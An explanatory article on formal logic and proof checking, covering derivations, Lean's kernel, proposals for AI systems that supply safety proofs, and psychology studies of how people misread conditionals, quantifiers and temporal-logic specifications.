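# Can people read and check formal logical arguments, and does checking still work when machines write them at great length?

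## What does checking a formal argument involve?

Formal logic studies arguments in languages with an exact grammar and exact meanings. An argument starts from statements called premises, which should support its conclusion. In a formal language, there is a definite answer to what a sentence means and whether it follows from another, while two careful readers of English can disagree about both. A person or a fairly simple computer program can therefore test a formal argument step by step. Mathematicians use formal arguments to confirm difficult theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip or a piece of software does what it should. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems supply formal proofs that their actions are safe, so that people can rely on the proofs without having to trust the systems.

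### Formulas, rules and derivations

*Classical Logic* (Shapiro and Kouri Kissel, 2018), an encyclopedia entry on the standard system, defines a formal language as a set of strings on a fixed alphabet, with explicit rules for building longer formulas out of shorter ones. A formal statement is a claim in such a language. The rules give each formula exactly one structure, whereas a sentence in English can have more than one. The entry's example is "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which implies that John is married on only one of its two readings. In a formal language, brackets show which reading is meant.

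A rule of inference is a pattern for deriving a formula from one or more others. Under the best-known rule, "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". A derivation is a sequence of such steps from premises to conclusion, each justified by a stated rule. The rules depend only on the shapes of the formulas, so a program can apply them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Having a derivation is a different property from validity, but Shapiro and Kouri Kissel show, as a theorem, that in the standard system an argument has a derivation if and only if it is valid. Logicians also call a set of rules sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a proof-checking program sound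 if it never accepts a wrong derivation.

### A worked example

Suppose a county official reasons as follows. Every bridge in the county was inspected; some inspected structure failed; so some bridge failed.

To put this into first-order logic, the standard formal language for talk about objects and their properties, let *x* stand for any structure in the county. Let B(x) mean that *x* is a bridge, I(x) that someone has inspected *x*, and F(x) that *x* has failed. The argument becomes:

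- Premise: ∀x (B(x) → I(x))
- Premise: ∃x (I(x) ∧ F(x))
- Conclusion: ∃x (B(x) ∧ F(x))

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The arrow → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and" (some books print & instead). The outer brackets mark how much of the formula each ∀ or ∃ governs. So the top line means "for every structure *x*, if *x* is a bridge, then someone has inspected *x*".

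The argument is invalid because it has a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One counterexample is a county with one bridge and one tunnel, both inspected, where only the tunnel has failed. The premises are true there, since every bridge has been inspected and some inspected structure has failed, but the conclusion is false, since no bridge has failed. One counterexample is enough to make an argument invalid. Even if a bridge did fail in the official's own county, the conclusion would be true but the premises still wouldn't guarantee it.

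We can change the second premise to "nothing inspected has failed" and the conclusion to "no bridge has failed". The new premise is ∀x (I(x) → ¬F(x)), where ¬ means "not", or, in words, anything inspected has not failed. This argument is valid, as a short derivation shows.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x (B(x) → I(x)) | Premise |
| 2 | ∀x (I(x) → ¬F(x)) | Premise |
| 3 | B(a) | Assumption: let *a* be any bridge |
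| 4 | B(a) → I(a) | Line 1, applied to *a* |
| 5 | I(a) | Lines 3 and 4, by the rule "P, and if P then Q, so Q" |
| 6 | I(a) → ¬F(a) | Line 2, applied to *a* |
| 7 | ¬F(a) | Lines 5 and 6, by the same rule |
| 8 | B(a) → ¬F(a) | Lines 3 to 7: the assumption B(a) led to ¬F(a) |
| 9 | ∀x (B(x) → ¬F(x)) | Line 8, since *a* could be any structure |

### Four tasks for a checker

Someone who wants to rely on line 9 has several jobs to do, and they call for different skills.

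One part of checking is reading the formulas, which means working out in what situations each would be true. Line 1 is true in a county where inspectors visited every structure, and also in a county with no bridges at all. A reader who takes it to mean that inspectors visited *only* bridges has misread it, and on that reading the official's original argument would be valid.

Checking a step is a narrower job. To confirm line 5, a checker compares it with lines 3 and 4 and with the pattern of the rule. The checker doesn't need to know anything about bridges. All nine lines would still follow if B meant "is a whale", I meant "is a mammal" and F meant "has gills".

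A checker also has to ask whether the formulas mean what the official meant. Logicians call translating ordinary language into a formal language formalisation, and they call a formal statement faithful if it keeps the original claim's meaning. "Failed" might mean that a structure collapsed, or that it got a bad report from the inspectors. The official might have meant this year's inspections, but I(x) has no date, so an inspection in 1985 would satisfy it. A well-formed formula that misses the intended meaning is a misformalisation. Checking the steps will never expose a misformalisation, because every step can follow correctly from the wrong formula.

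Finally, somebody has to check whether the premises are true by looking at the records and the bridges. If the county's list omits an old footbridge that no inspector has ever visited, line 1 is false. The argument is still valid, but it is not sound, and the footbridge may have collapsed.

### From Leibniz to AI systems that come with proofs

The hope that checking steps could settle real disagreements is at least as old as Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. In *The True Method*, a manuscript that probably dates from 1677, he asked why mathematicians avoid errors that other scholars make. He answered that mathematicians can run easy tests on symbols instead of on the things themselves. To check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105, one can repeat the multiplication on paper or cast out nines, instead of counting out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. To cast out nines, one repeatedly adds the digits of each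 number until a single digit remains, which gives 3 for 1,677 and 5 for 365. Their product, 15, reduces to 6, which matches the digit for 612,105.

Leibniz reasoned that if people had symbols as exact as these for all their thoughts, they could test any argument in the same way. If someone doubted a conclusion, he would reply, "Let us calculate, sir." He expected the new language to be very hard to create but very easy to learn. He also assumed that although few people can discover a proof, "every person is capable of judging a proof". He offered no evidence for this claim about human abilities except the thought that an argument that failed to convince careful readers would not deserve to be called a proof.

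Leibniz thought calculation could establish only what follows from the information given, which would have to come from experience. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, the English translation of an older French study, writes that fallacies would stand out like spelling mistakes, but the person calculating would stop attending to what the signs mean. Leibniz accepted this because he thought no long piece of reasoning was possible otherwise.

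Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite Leibniz as a forerunner and apply the idea to AI. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is comparatively easy. A verifier for Metamath, an established formal proof language, takes 300 lines of code, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. However intelligent an AI system becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a falsehood, so people can accept its proofs without knowing its motives. In their words, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People also keep control of the specification, the formal statement of what a system must or may do, although Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help complete it.

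*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a safety guarantee for an AI system on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces "an auditable proof certificate" that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, up to level 10. A level 9 verifier establishes a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold if the world model is right. At level 10 the proof must also be short enough for people to follow and check. A footnote drops that requirement for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the verifier's code, which can be a few hundred lines long. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects doubts that anyone could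 prove that a complex system in an unpredictable world meets such a specification.

The strategy has two versions. In full reading, a person reads the whole derivation and checks every step. In program checking, a program checks the derivation and a person reads only the proved statement and the definitions behind it. Program checking relieves people of one of the four tasks, but they must still read the statement, judge whether it is faithful, and judge whether the premises are true. The footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues overstates how much this helps, because someone who understood the verifier but not the specification would know that the proof was correct without knowing what it proved. In their main text, Dalrymple and colleagues treat good specifications as hard to write, and some of their proposals have people audit the specification and the world model.

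### Proof assistants and kernels

Proof assistants are programs that check derivations that people or AI systems write in them. Examples include Isabelle, Mizar and Coq. The most widely used is Lean, which its creator Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives its library, Mathlib, as the main reason for choosing Lean. Mathlib is a large collection of definitions and theorems that people have reviewed. By March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors, according to Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes, *Lean* (2026).

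A proof assistant's kernel checks the proofs. Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of code. Everything else, including any AI system that proposes proofs, counts as untrusted search. It can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because the kernel checks its output. Freer and Subramanian compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it with much less work.

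In Lean the valid bridge argument looks like this:

```
theorem no_bridge_failed {S : Type} (B I F : S → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, B x → I x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, I x → ¬ F x) :
    ∀ x, B x → ¬ F x :=
  fun x hb => h2 x (h1 x hb)
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It introduces a collection S of objects and three properties B, I and F, names the two premises h1 and h2, and ends with the conclusion. The last line is the proof. It takes any object x and the assumption, named hb, that x has property B. It then uses h1 to show that x has property I, and h2 to show that x does not have property F. These steps correspond to lines 3 to 9 in the table.

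In program checking, a person reads the four lines of the statement and the kernel checks the fifth. This saves no effort with so short a proof, but it matters a great deal for a result such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Its Lean proof is 17 million lines long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

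The example also shows the limit of what the kernel checks. The word "bridge" occurs only in the theorem's name, and the kernel would accept the same proof under any other name. It confirms that the conclusion follows for any three properties. The letters stand for bridges, inspections and failures only because the person who chose them meant them to.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker's detection rate is the share of errors it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct steps, or correct arguments, it rejects. For example, casting out nines never rejects a correct multiplication, so its false alarm rate is zero. But it misses any wrong answer that differs from the right one by a multiple of nine, which includes every answer with two digits swapped, such as 612,150 for 612,105. If wrong answers were random, it would catch about eight in nine of them.

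A single accuracy figure combines the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose two people each judge 100 arguments, of which 10 contain an error. The first accepts everything, so she is right about the 90 good arguments and wrong about the 10 bad ones. Her accuracy is 90 per cent and her detection rate is zero. The second catches all 10 errors but also rejects 10 of the good arguments. His accuracy is also 90 per cent, but he is a much better safeguard, with a detection rate of 100 per cent and a false alarm rate of 11 per cent.

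Accuracy also depends on the proportion of arguments that are wrong. If the same two people check 100 arguments of which half are wrong, her accuracy drops to 50 per cent and his rises to about 94 per cent, though neither has changed how they judge. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A false alarm usually means that somebody has to recheck a correct step, whereas a missed error can lead people to accept a false conclusion as proved.

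## Why is logical notation easy to misread?

A formula has one exact meaning, but a reader can still misunderstand it. Sometimes the reader doesn't know a symbol, and a few minutes with a textbook would help. People who know the symbols also make mistakes, many of which psychologists have traced to ordinary habits of language, vision and memory. A reader can check every step correctly and still not notice a misread premise, just as they can miss a misformalisation.

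### Conditionals and matching bias

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle about four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, B, 3 and 4. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other, which is written A → 3. Which cards does one have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is A and 4. A card breaks the rule only if it has an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other. The A card might have a different number on its back, and the 4 card might have an A. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, write that typically fewer than 10 per cent of people get this right. Most choose the A alone, or the A and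 the 3.

One explanation is matching bias, which *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning* (1998) defines as a tendency to see cases as relevant when their wording matches the rule. Jonathan Evans and his colleague Lynch tested this in 1973 by putting "not" into the rule. If the rule is "if A, then not 3", the cards to turn over are the A and the 3, so someone who just picks the matching cards will be right by luck. Stahl and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,326 people, who each solved one problem. The letters and numbers varied, but the table uses A and 3 throughout.

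| Rule | Correct cards | Share who chose exactly the correct cards | Share who chose exactly A and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A and 4 | 4% | 31% |
| If A, then not 3 | A and 3 | 41% | 41% |
| If not A, then 3 | B and 4 | 12% | 12% |
| If not A, then not 3 | B and 3 | 8% | 18% |

Adding one "not" raised the success rate from 4 to 41 per cent, although negation usually makes a sentence harder to understand. Matching can't fully explain people's choices, though, since only 12 per cent chose the A and the 3 for "if not A, then 3". Stahl and colleagues concluded that most people choose a combination of cards by some kind of reasoning, and that a "not" leads some of them to test the opposite of the rule. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises an analysis of 228 experiments that supports a similar view, that people pick out matching cases by intuition and possible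 counterexamples by deliberation.

The card task requires people to choose evidence, which is harder than reading a formula, and some researchers doubt that it measures reasoning about "if" at all. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) describes a more direct test, in which people see "if *p* then *q*" along with one more fact, and say what follows. Nearly everyone correctly infers *q* from *p*, but only about 60 per cent make the valid inference from not-*q* to not-*p*. About 75 per cent invalidly infer *p* from *q*, and about 55 per cent invalidly infer not-*q* from not-*p*. If people judged written arguments in the same way, they would detect the first fallacy about 25 per cent of the time and the second about 45 per cent of the time, and they would reject about 40 per cent of the valid arguments from not-*q*.

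These inferences make more sense in ordinary English. A parent who tells a child "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" usually also means that the child can't watch television without finishing it. The arrow in a formula doesn't have this second meaning, but readers may assume it does out of habit.

A logic course does little to fix this. Attridge and Inglis describe an experiment by Patricia Cheng and colleagues, who gave people 40 hours of training in the logic of conditionals, covering all four inferences, and found no significant improvement on four card tasks. Because of the doubts about those tasks, Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016) used a better measure in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, which followed students through a course in formal logic. Only students who had already encountered logic improved significantly.

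Attridge and Inglis also compared 44 English school students who took mathematics for a year with 38 who took literature. The mathematics students' reasoning changed more, but it moved towards treating "if *p* then *q*" as irrelevant whenever *p* is false. Someone who reads conditionals that way will reject both fallacies, but may also reject the valid inference from not-*q* to not-*p*, because it then takes an extra step of reasoning. So the training may help a checker catch more invalid inferences but also lead them to reject more valid ones.

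### The order of quantifiers

Swapping the order of the quantifiers ∀ and ∃ can change a formula's meaning. Let *x* stand for any bridge in the county and *y* for any inspector, and let V(y, x) mean that *y* has visited *x*.

- ∀x ∃y V(y, x): for every bridge there is an inspector who has visited it.
- ∃y ∀x V(y, x): there is an inspector who has visited every bridge.

Suppose a county has two bridges, North and South, and two inspectors, Ada and Ben. Ada has visited only North, and Ben has visited only South. Let V(y, x) mean that inspector *y* has visited bridge *x*. Then ∀x ∃y V(y, x) is true because each bridge has had a visitor, but ∃y ∀x V(y, x) is false because neither inspector has visited both bridges. The choice of *y* can depend on *x* only if ∃y comes after ∀x.

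A reader who tries only a few quick examples can easily miss the difference. With two bridges and two inspectors, there are 16 possible records of who has visited what, and the formulas differ in truth value in only two of them, the one above and the same record with Ada and Ben swapped. In the other 14, a reader who has mixed up the formulas will still get the right answer. With three bridges and three inspectors, the formulas differ in 174 of 512 records.

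English doesn't train people to pay attention to the order of "some" and "every". "An inspector has visited every bridge" can mean that one inspector visited them all or that each bridge was visited by some inspector, and listeners rely on context to decide. Readers also make mistakes about where a "not" goes. *Evaluating Automatic Difficulty Estimation of Logic Formalization Exercises* (2022) reports earlier research which found that people have trouble telling ¬∃x F(x) from ∃x ¬F(x). If F means "has failed", ¬∃x F(x) means that no bridge has failed, while ∃x ¬F(x) means only that at least one bridge hasn't, which is true even if nine out of ten have.

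### Holding several relations in mind

Formulas get harder as the quantifiers pile up. Let *z* stand for any year and *w* for any report, and let R(w, y, x, z) mean that *w* is a report that *y* wrote about *x* in year *z*. Consider:

∀x ∃y ∀z ∃w R(w, y, x, z)

The formula means that every bridge has an inspector, the same one each year, who has written a report on it every year. It has four variables, and whether a given report satisfies it depends on the other three: the bridge, the inspector and the year. Moving ∃y (the inspector) one place to the right, past ∀z (the year), would allow a different inspector each year. The definition of a continuous function, which many mathematics students meet early on, also has four quantified variables, along with a function that relates them.

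Psychologists usually estimate that young adults can keep three to five meaningful units active at once in working memory. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate to one another by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, fertiliser might help tomatoes more in wet soil than in dry soil, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference is bigger in sun than in shade, the interaction is three-way. They chose these problems because people can't easily break them into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

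Confidence fell along with performance, according to the University of Queensland (2005), which suggests that people can tell when a problem is too much for them. But the university also warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task. A reader who did this with the formula above might drop the years and conclude that one report per bridge was enough.

Formulas are easier than Halford's graphs in one respect, because a patient reader can work through them piece by piece. The reader can pick one bridge and one inspector, check whether that inspector has reported on that bridge every year, and then move on to the next pair, without ever holding more than a few things in mind. So a formula with five variables isn't necessarily too hard for anyone, but a quick reading of it deserves little trust.

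### Spacing and visual grouping

Brackets and conventions determine which parts of a formula belong together, and the space between symbols has no formal meaning. Readers use the space all the same. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, showed 51 undergraduates 240 equations each and asked whether the two sides were always equal. Here is one in the same style, where * means "times":

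```
a+b * c+d  =  c+d * a+b
```

The equation looks right because its spacing suggests adding *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, then multiplying the results. But multiplication comes before addition, so the left side is *a* + (*b* × *c*) + *d*. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9.

Landy and Goldstone analysed the 44 students who scored at least 60 per cent on normally spaced equations. When the answer depended on doing multiplication first, these students were right 93.7 per cent of the time if the spacing agreed with that rule, but only about 55 per cent of the time, close to guessing, if it didn't. When the order of operations made no difference to the answer, spacing changed accuracy by only 2 percentage points, so odd spacing wasn't just distracting people. All but one of the 44 did better with helpful spacing, even though the instructions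 had reminded them of the rule and they saw after every equation whether they had been right.

The experiment used algebra, but logical notation relies on similar conventions. Most books and proof assistants group ∧ before →, so this formula means "if P and Q, then R":

```
P  ∧  Q→R
```

The spacing in P ∧ Q→R suggests "P, and if Q then R", but under the usual precedence rules the formula means "if P and Q, then R". If P is false, the formula is true, but the misreading makes it false. A proof assistant would ignore the spacing, so a person could parse the line differently from the program.

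### Translating between English and logic

Logic students spend much of their time translating English sentences into formulas, and a large collection of their answers shows where they go wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic*, Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues (2008) studied students' answers to one exercise of 20 sentences from a widely used course. An automatic grader had marked each answer by testing whether it was logically equivalent to a correct one. The data included 148,681 wrong translations from 11,925 students.

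The most common mistake, at 26 per cent of all errors, was writing a conditional backwards. In another 18 per cent, students wrote "if and only if" where a plain conditional was correct. The phrase "only if" caused the most trouble. The exercise included both "*a* is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of *b*" and "if *a* is a tetrahedron then it is in front of *d*", which have the same logical form. Students gave 8,981 wrong answers to the first and 1,361 to the second. In 58 per cent of the wrong answers to the first, they had written "if and only if".

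"The bridge is open only if it has passed inspection" translates to Open(b) → Passed(b). The reverse, Passed(b) → Open(b), is false if the bridge has passed inspection but is closed for painting, although the original sentence can still be true.

Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with logic. For "At least one of *a*, *c*, and *e* is a cube", 758 answers referred to *a*, *b* and *c* instead. Barker-Plummer and colleagues think people followed the alphabet out of habit, just as they might dial a familiar phone number instead of a similar one. Wrong letters accounted for 20 per cent of errors in sentences whose letters skipped part of the alphabet, compared with 4 per cent in the others.

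These percentages are shares of the errors, and most translations are correct. Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox count about 12 per cent of 2.3 million student translations as wrong in *Using edit distance to analyse errors in a natural language to logic translation corpus*. Writing a formula also differs from reading one. *STL* (2023) reviews one study of a specification language, where people had many misconceptions when translating from English but tended to do well when translating into English. Still, checking whether a formula is faithful means comparing it with an English sentence, and someone who thinks "only if" means "if and only if" will approve the wrong formula.

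### How notation helps, and what practice changes

But formal notation also makes some mistakes easier to avoid. Rereading "an inspector has visited every bridge" won't reveal which meaning the writer intended, whereas a confused reader of ∃y ∀x V(y, x) can slow down and work it out. Notation also lets checkers rely on the page instead of memory. While checking one step, they can forget every line that the step doesn't use. So checking a single step can stay easy even in a very long derivation, although understanding a statement with many nested quantifiers remains hard.

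Better presentation helps too. Landy and Goldstone's students did better with exaggerated but helpful spacing than with normal spacing, so software that spaced formulas according to their structure might prevent some misreadings. Matching bias fell by about a third when Stahl and colleagues labelled cards "a number which is not 4" instead of leaving people to see that a different number counts as not 4.

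Practice can fix misunderstandings of particular phrases and conventions, and the course that Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis studied suggests that reasoning about conditionals improves with enough exposure. Knowing the subject also helps. Case and Speer (2019) found that students who struggled with abstract conditionals did better with conditionals about calculus, and that some succeeded by generating examples. Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, propose that this ability to produce and sort examples is central to how knowledge affects deduction. If they are right, skill at reading formulas about calculus may not carry over to formulas about railway signals.

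There is less evidence that practice raises the number of variables people can relate at once. According to *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post about Halford's experiment, the participants were academics used to interpreting that kind of data, yet they did no better than chance with five variables. Experience can, however, change how much counts as a single unit. A mathematician can take in "*f* is continuous" as one familiar idea without thinking about the four quantified variables behind it. This depends on having seen the definition before, so an expert reading a page of new definitions has to build up new units from scratch.

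## How accurately can people tell what a formal specification allows?

A formula about which inspector has visited which bridge describes a fixed situation. Specifications for robots and software usually have to describe behaviour over time, and even a short one may allow thousands of behaviours. Before approving a specification, someone has to judge whether any behaviour it allows would be unacceptable. Engineers call this validation, as distinct from verification, which means establishing that a system meets its specification. A program can often do the verification.

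### Formulas about time

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" (it stands for "globally"), F means "eventually" (from "finally"), and U means "until". Suppose *a* means that a bridge's alarm is sounding, *c* that the bridge is closed to traffic, and *p* that it passes an inspection. A safety rule for the bridge might be:

G (a → (c U p))

The formula means that whenever the alarm is sounding, the bridge is closed until it passes an inspection. A reader can work out what the formula allows by imagining different histories of the bridge, which researchers call traces, and checking which ones satisfy it. In each of these histories, the alarm sounds only on Monday.

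| What happens | Does it satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|
| The bridge closes on Monday, passes an inspection on Thursday and reopens | Yes |
| The bridge closes on Monday, passes an inspection on Thursday and never reopens | Yes |
| The bridge closes on Monday and never passes an inspection | No |
| The bridge stays open on Monday, closes on Tuesday and passes an inspection on Thursday | No |
| The bridge passes an inspection on Monday and never closes | Yes |

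The formula c U p requires the bridge to pass an inspection eventually, because it implies F p, whereas "closed until it passes an inspection" doesn't require this in everyday English. The formula also doesn't restrict what happens after the bridge passes, so the bridge can stay closed for good.

These operators, along with X for "in the next state", belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits. For example, G[0,30] (d > 1) means that the distance *d* stays above 1 from time 0 to time 30.

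### The capture-the-flag experiments

Researchers who work on autonomous robots often describe temporal formulas as easy for people to interpret. For *STL*, published in 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None of the 25 they found had tested the claim on anyone except the authors, so they tested it themselves on 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the rest came from research groups in formal methods, the field that applies logic to the design of software and hardware.

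Each participant judged 30 cases. Each case paired a map for a game of capture the flag with an STL specification that limited the blue team's moves. To win, blue had to avoid any red players, who stood still, then reach the flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan would satisfy it and still lose. Before starting, they learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

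On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning they guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, more than the average participant.

Participants tended to answer that a specification was valid. Most of their answers about valid specifications were therefore right, but most of their answers about specifications that allowed blue to lose were wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer with this habit would detect few faulty specifications.

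The scoring was a little harsh, because a participant who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit. Some of the answers marked wrong would therefore have done no harm in practice.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and some who knew the field well did badly. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The others were only slightly more confident in their right answers. Halford's participants, by contrast, lost confidence when the graphs became too hard for them.

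The experiment gives little reason to blame the symbols for people's errors. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. More complex specifications weren't significantly harder either, although there was a slight trend that way. The specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols and had at most four levels of nesting, so this is weak evidence about the much longer ones that real robots need.

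In 2024 Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues published a second experiment, also titled *STL*, which tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red one. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

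A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups first had to draw paths for the blue player that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each path satisfied the specification. The control group got 62 per cent right, the group that drew paths without feedback 66 per cent, and the group with feedback 67 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant, although the groups that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task.

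The paths help to explain why. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification, so many participants were reasoning about behaviour that it didn't allow. But people could draw correct paths and still give the wrong answer. When a specification was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had found three permitted ways to win without noticing that the specification also permitted a loss. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and looking for a way to let it.

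Allowing for guessing, the second group read specifications only slightly better than the first. Random guessing scores 33 per cent with three options and 50 per cent with two, so the groups' scores of 45 and 65 per cent beat it by 12 and 15 points. The scores are also hard to compare because the second experiment used a different game and longer formulas, of 43 to 97 symbols, and because Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up on the task and would probably have lowered the average. In the second experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on how researchers set up the task.

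### Misconceptions about linear temporal logic

The capture-the-flag results don't show whether people misread the formulas or understood them but failed to foresee the consequences. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied reading more directly. Two of them had attended a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience noticed, though many knew some LTL. This made them wonder how common such mistakes were.

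They first had 90 students write questions for one another. They then used the questions that produced the most revealing errors to test two more groups of students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested more students, along with people from a symposium about a version of LTL for behaviour that ends. The first three rows of the table come from the earlier study and the other three from the later one.

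| Group | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students who had taken several classes on LTL | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 31 students who had only a textbook to learn from | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |

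The groups didn't all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group did better at describing formulas than at writing them, which is encouraging if machines are going to write specifications for people to read.

But some people who describe a formula correctly may still misunderstand it. They can translate "Red U Green" as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what U requires. The trace questions revealed two common mistakes of this kind. Some people thought "until" could hold even if the second event never happened, so they would have accepted the bridge that closes and never passes an inspection. In the descriptions, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud showed signs of this belief. Others thought the first condition had to stop when the second began, so they would have rejected the bridge that passes its inspection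 and stays closed.

The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out an "always". In the bridge rule, this would leave a → (c U p), which covers only an alarm at the first moment of the bridge's history. If the alarm sounded later, the bridge could stay open.

Researchers made some of the same mistakes as students. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Several people, including two formal methods researchers, wrote in effect F (r ∧ X G ¬r), which means that at some point the light is on and from the next state onwards it stays off. They were probably thinking of the first time the light comes on. But the formula is also true if the light flashes ten times, because the last flash satisfies it. A correct answer is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), which also requires the light to be off in every earlier state.

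Replacing the symbols with English words can create new problems. One group used a language that wrote the operator X as "after". Some students wrote "Red after not Red", as they would in English, although the operator applies to only one formula. The software accepted this but gave it a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the language's board, which agreed to change the rule that allowed such formulas.

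These error rates probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas, because the researchers chose questions known to cause trouble. But a real specification may contain many formulas. If a reader had only a 5 per cent chance of misreading each one, and the mistakes were independent, they would have about a 36 per cent chance of reading 20 formulas without a mistake.

### Trained readers of Z

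Some of the best results come from studies of Z, a specification language that describes what each operation in a program does to stored data. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who all knew some Z and had training in logic. Most were university staff, and the rest were students and software professionals. They worked without supervision or a time limit.

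One of the four experiments was about conditionals. In one problem, a specification for a nuclear reactor implied that if the coolant temperature was above a maximum, the status report would not be "OK". Participants had to work out what they could conclude about the temperature if the report was not "OK". The correct answer was "nothing", because the report might have had another cause.

Participants got 90 per cent of the problems right when the specification described a realistic system such as this one, and 79 per cent when it described colours and shapes. They resisted the two standard fallacies about conditionals 73 and 85 per cent of the time, and made the valid inference from not-*q* to not-*p* 83 per cent of the time. All three figures are well above those in the studies that Attridge and Inglis describe. Those studies used different problems, and the participants here had volunteered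 for what was in effect a logic exam, so training may not explain the whole difference. But within the experiment, people with more experience of Z did better.

In the other three experiments, however, the group with abstract content did better than the group with realistic content on many of the tasks. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, had already found in preliminary experiments that realistic and believable content could help or harm. A reader who knows how reactors work may rely on that knowledge instead of the formula.

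The form of a statement also affects how well people reason from it. A specification for a missile might include the rule "if the missile's position differs from the target's, the report is a miss". A reader who learns that the report is a hit has to reason backwards to conclude that the positions are the same. If the rule were "if the report is a hit, the positions are the same", which is equivalent when hit and miss are the only possible reports, the reader could apply it directly. A statistical model that Vinter and colleagues built from their results predicts that this change would cut an expert's chance of failing to draw the conclusion from 4.4 to 0.5 per cent, and a novice's from about 21 to 3 per cent. These numbers are rough, because the model explains only 18 per cent of the variation in people's answers, but rewriting a formula in an equivalent form takes very little effort.

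In one task in their pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. This is more worrying because adding reviewers helps much less if they all tend to misread a formula in the same way. A team might take their agreement as strong evidence that the specification was right.

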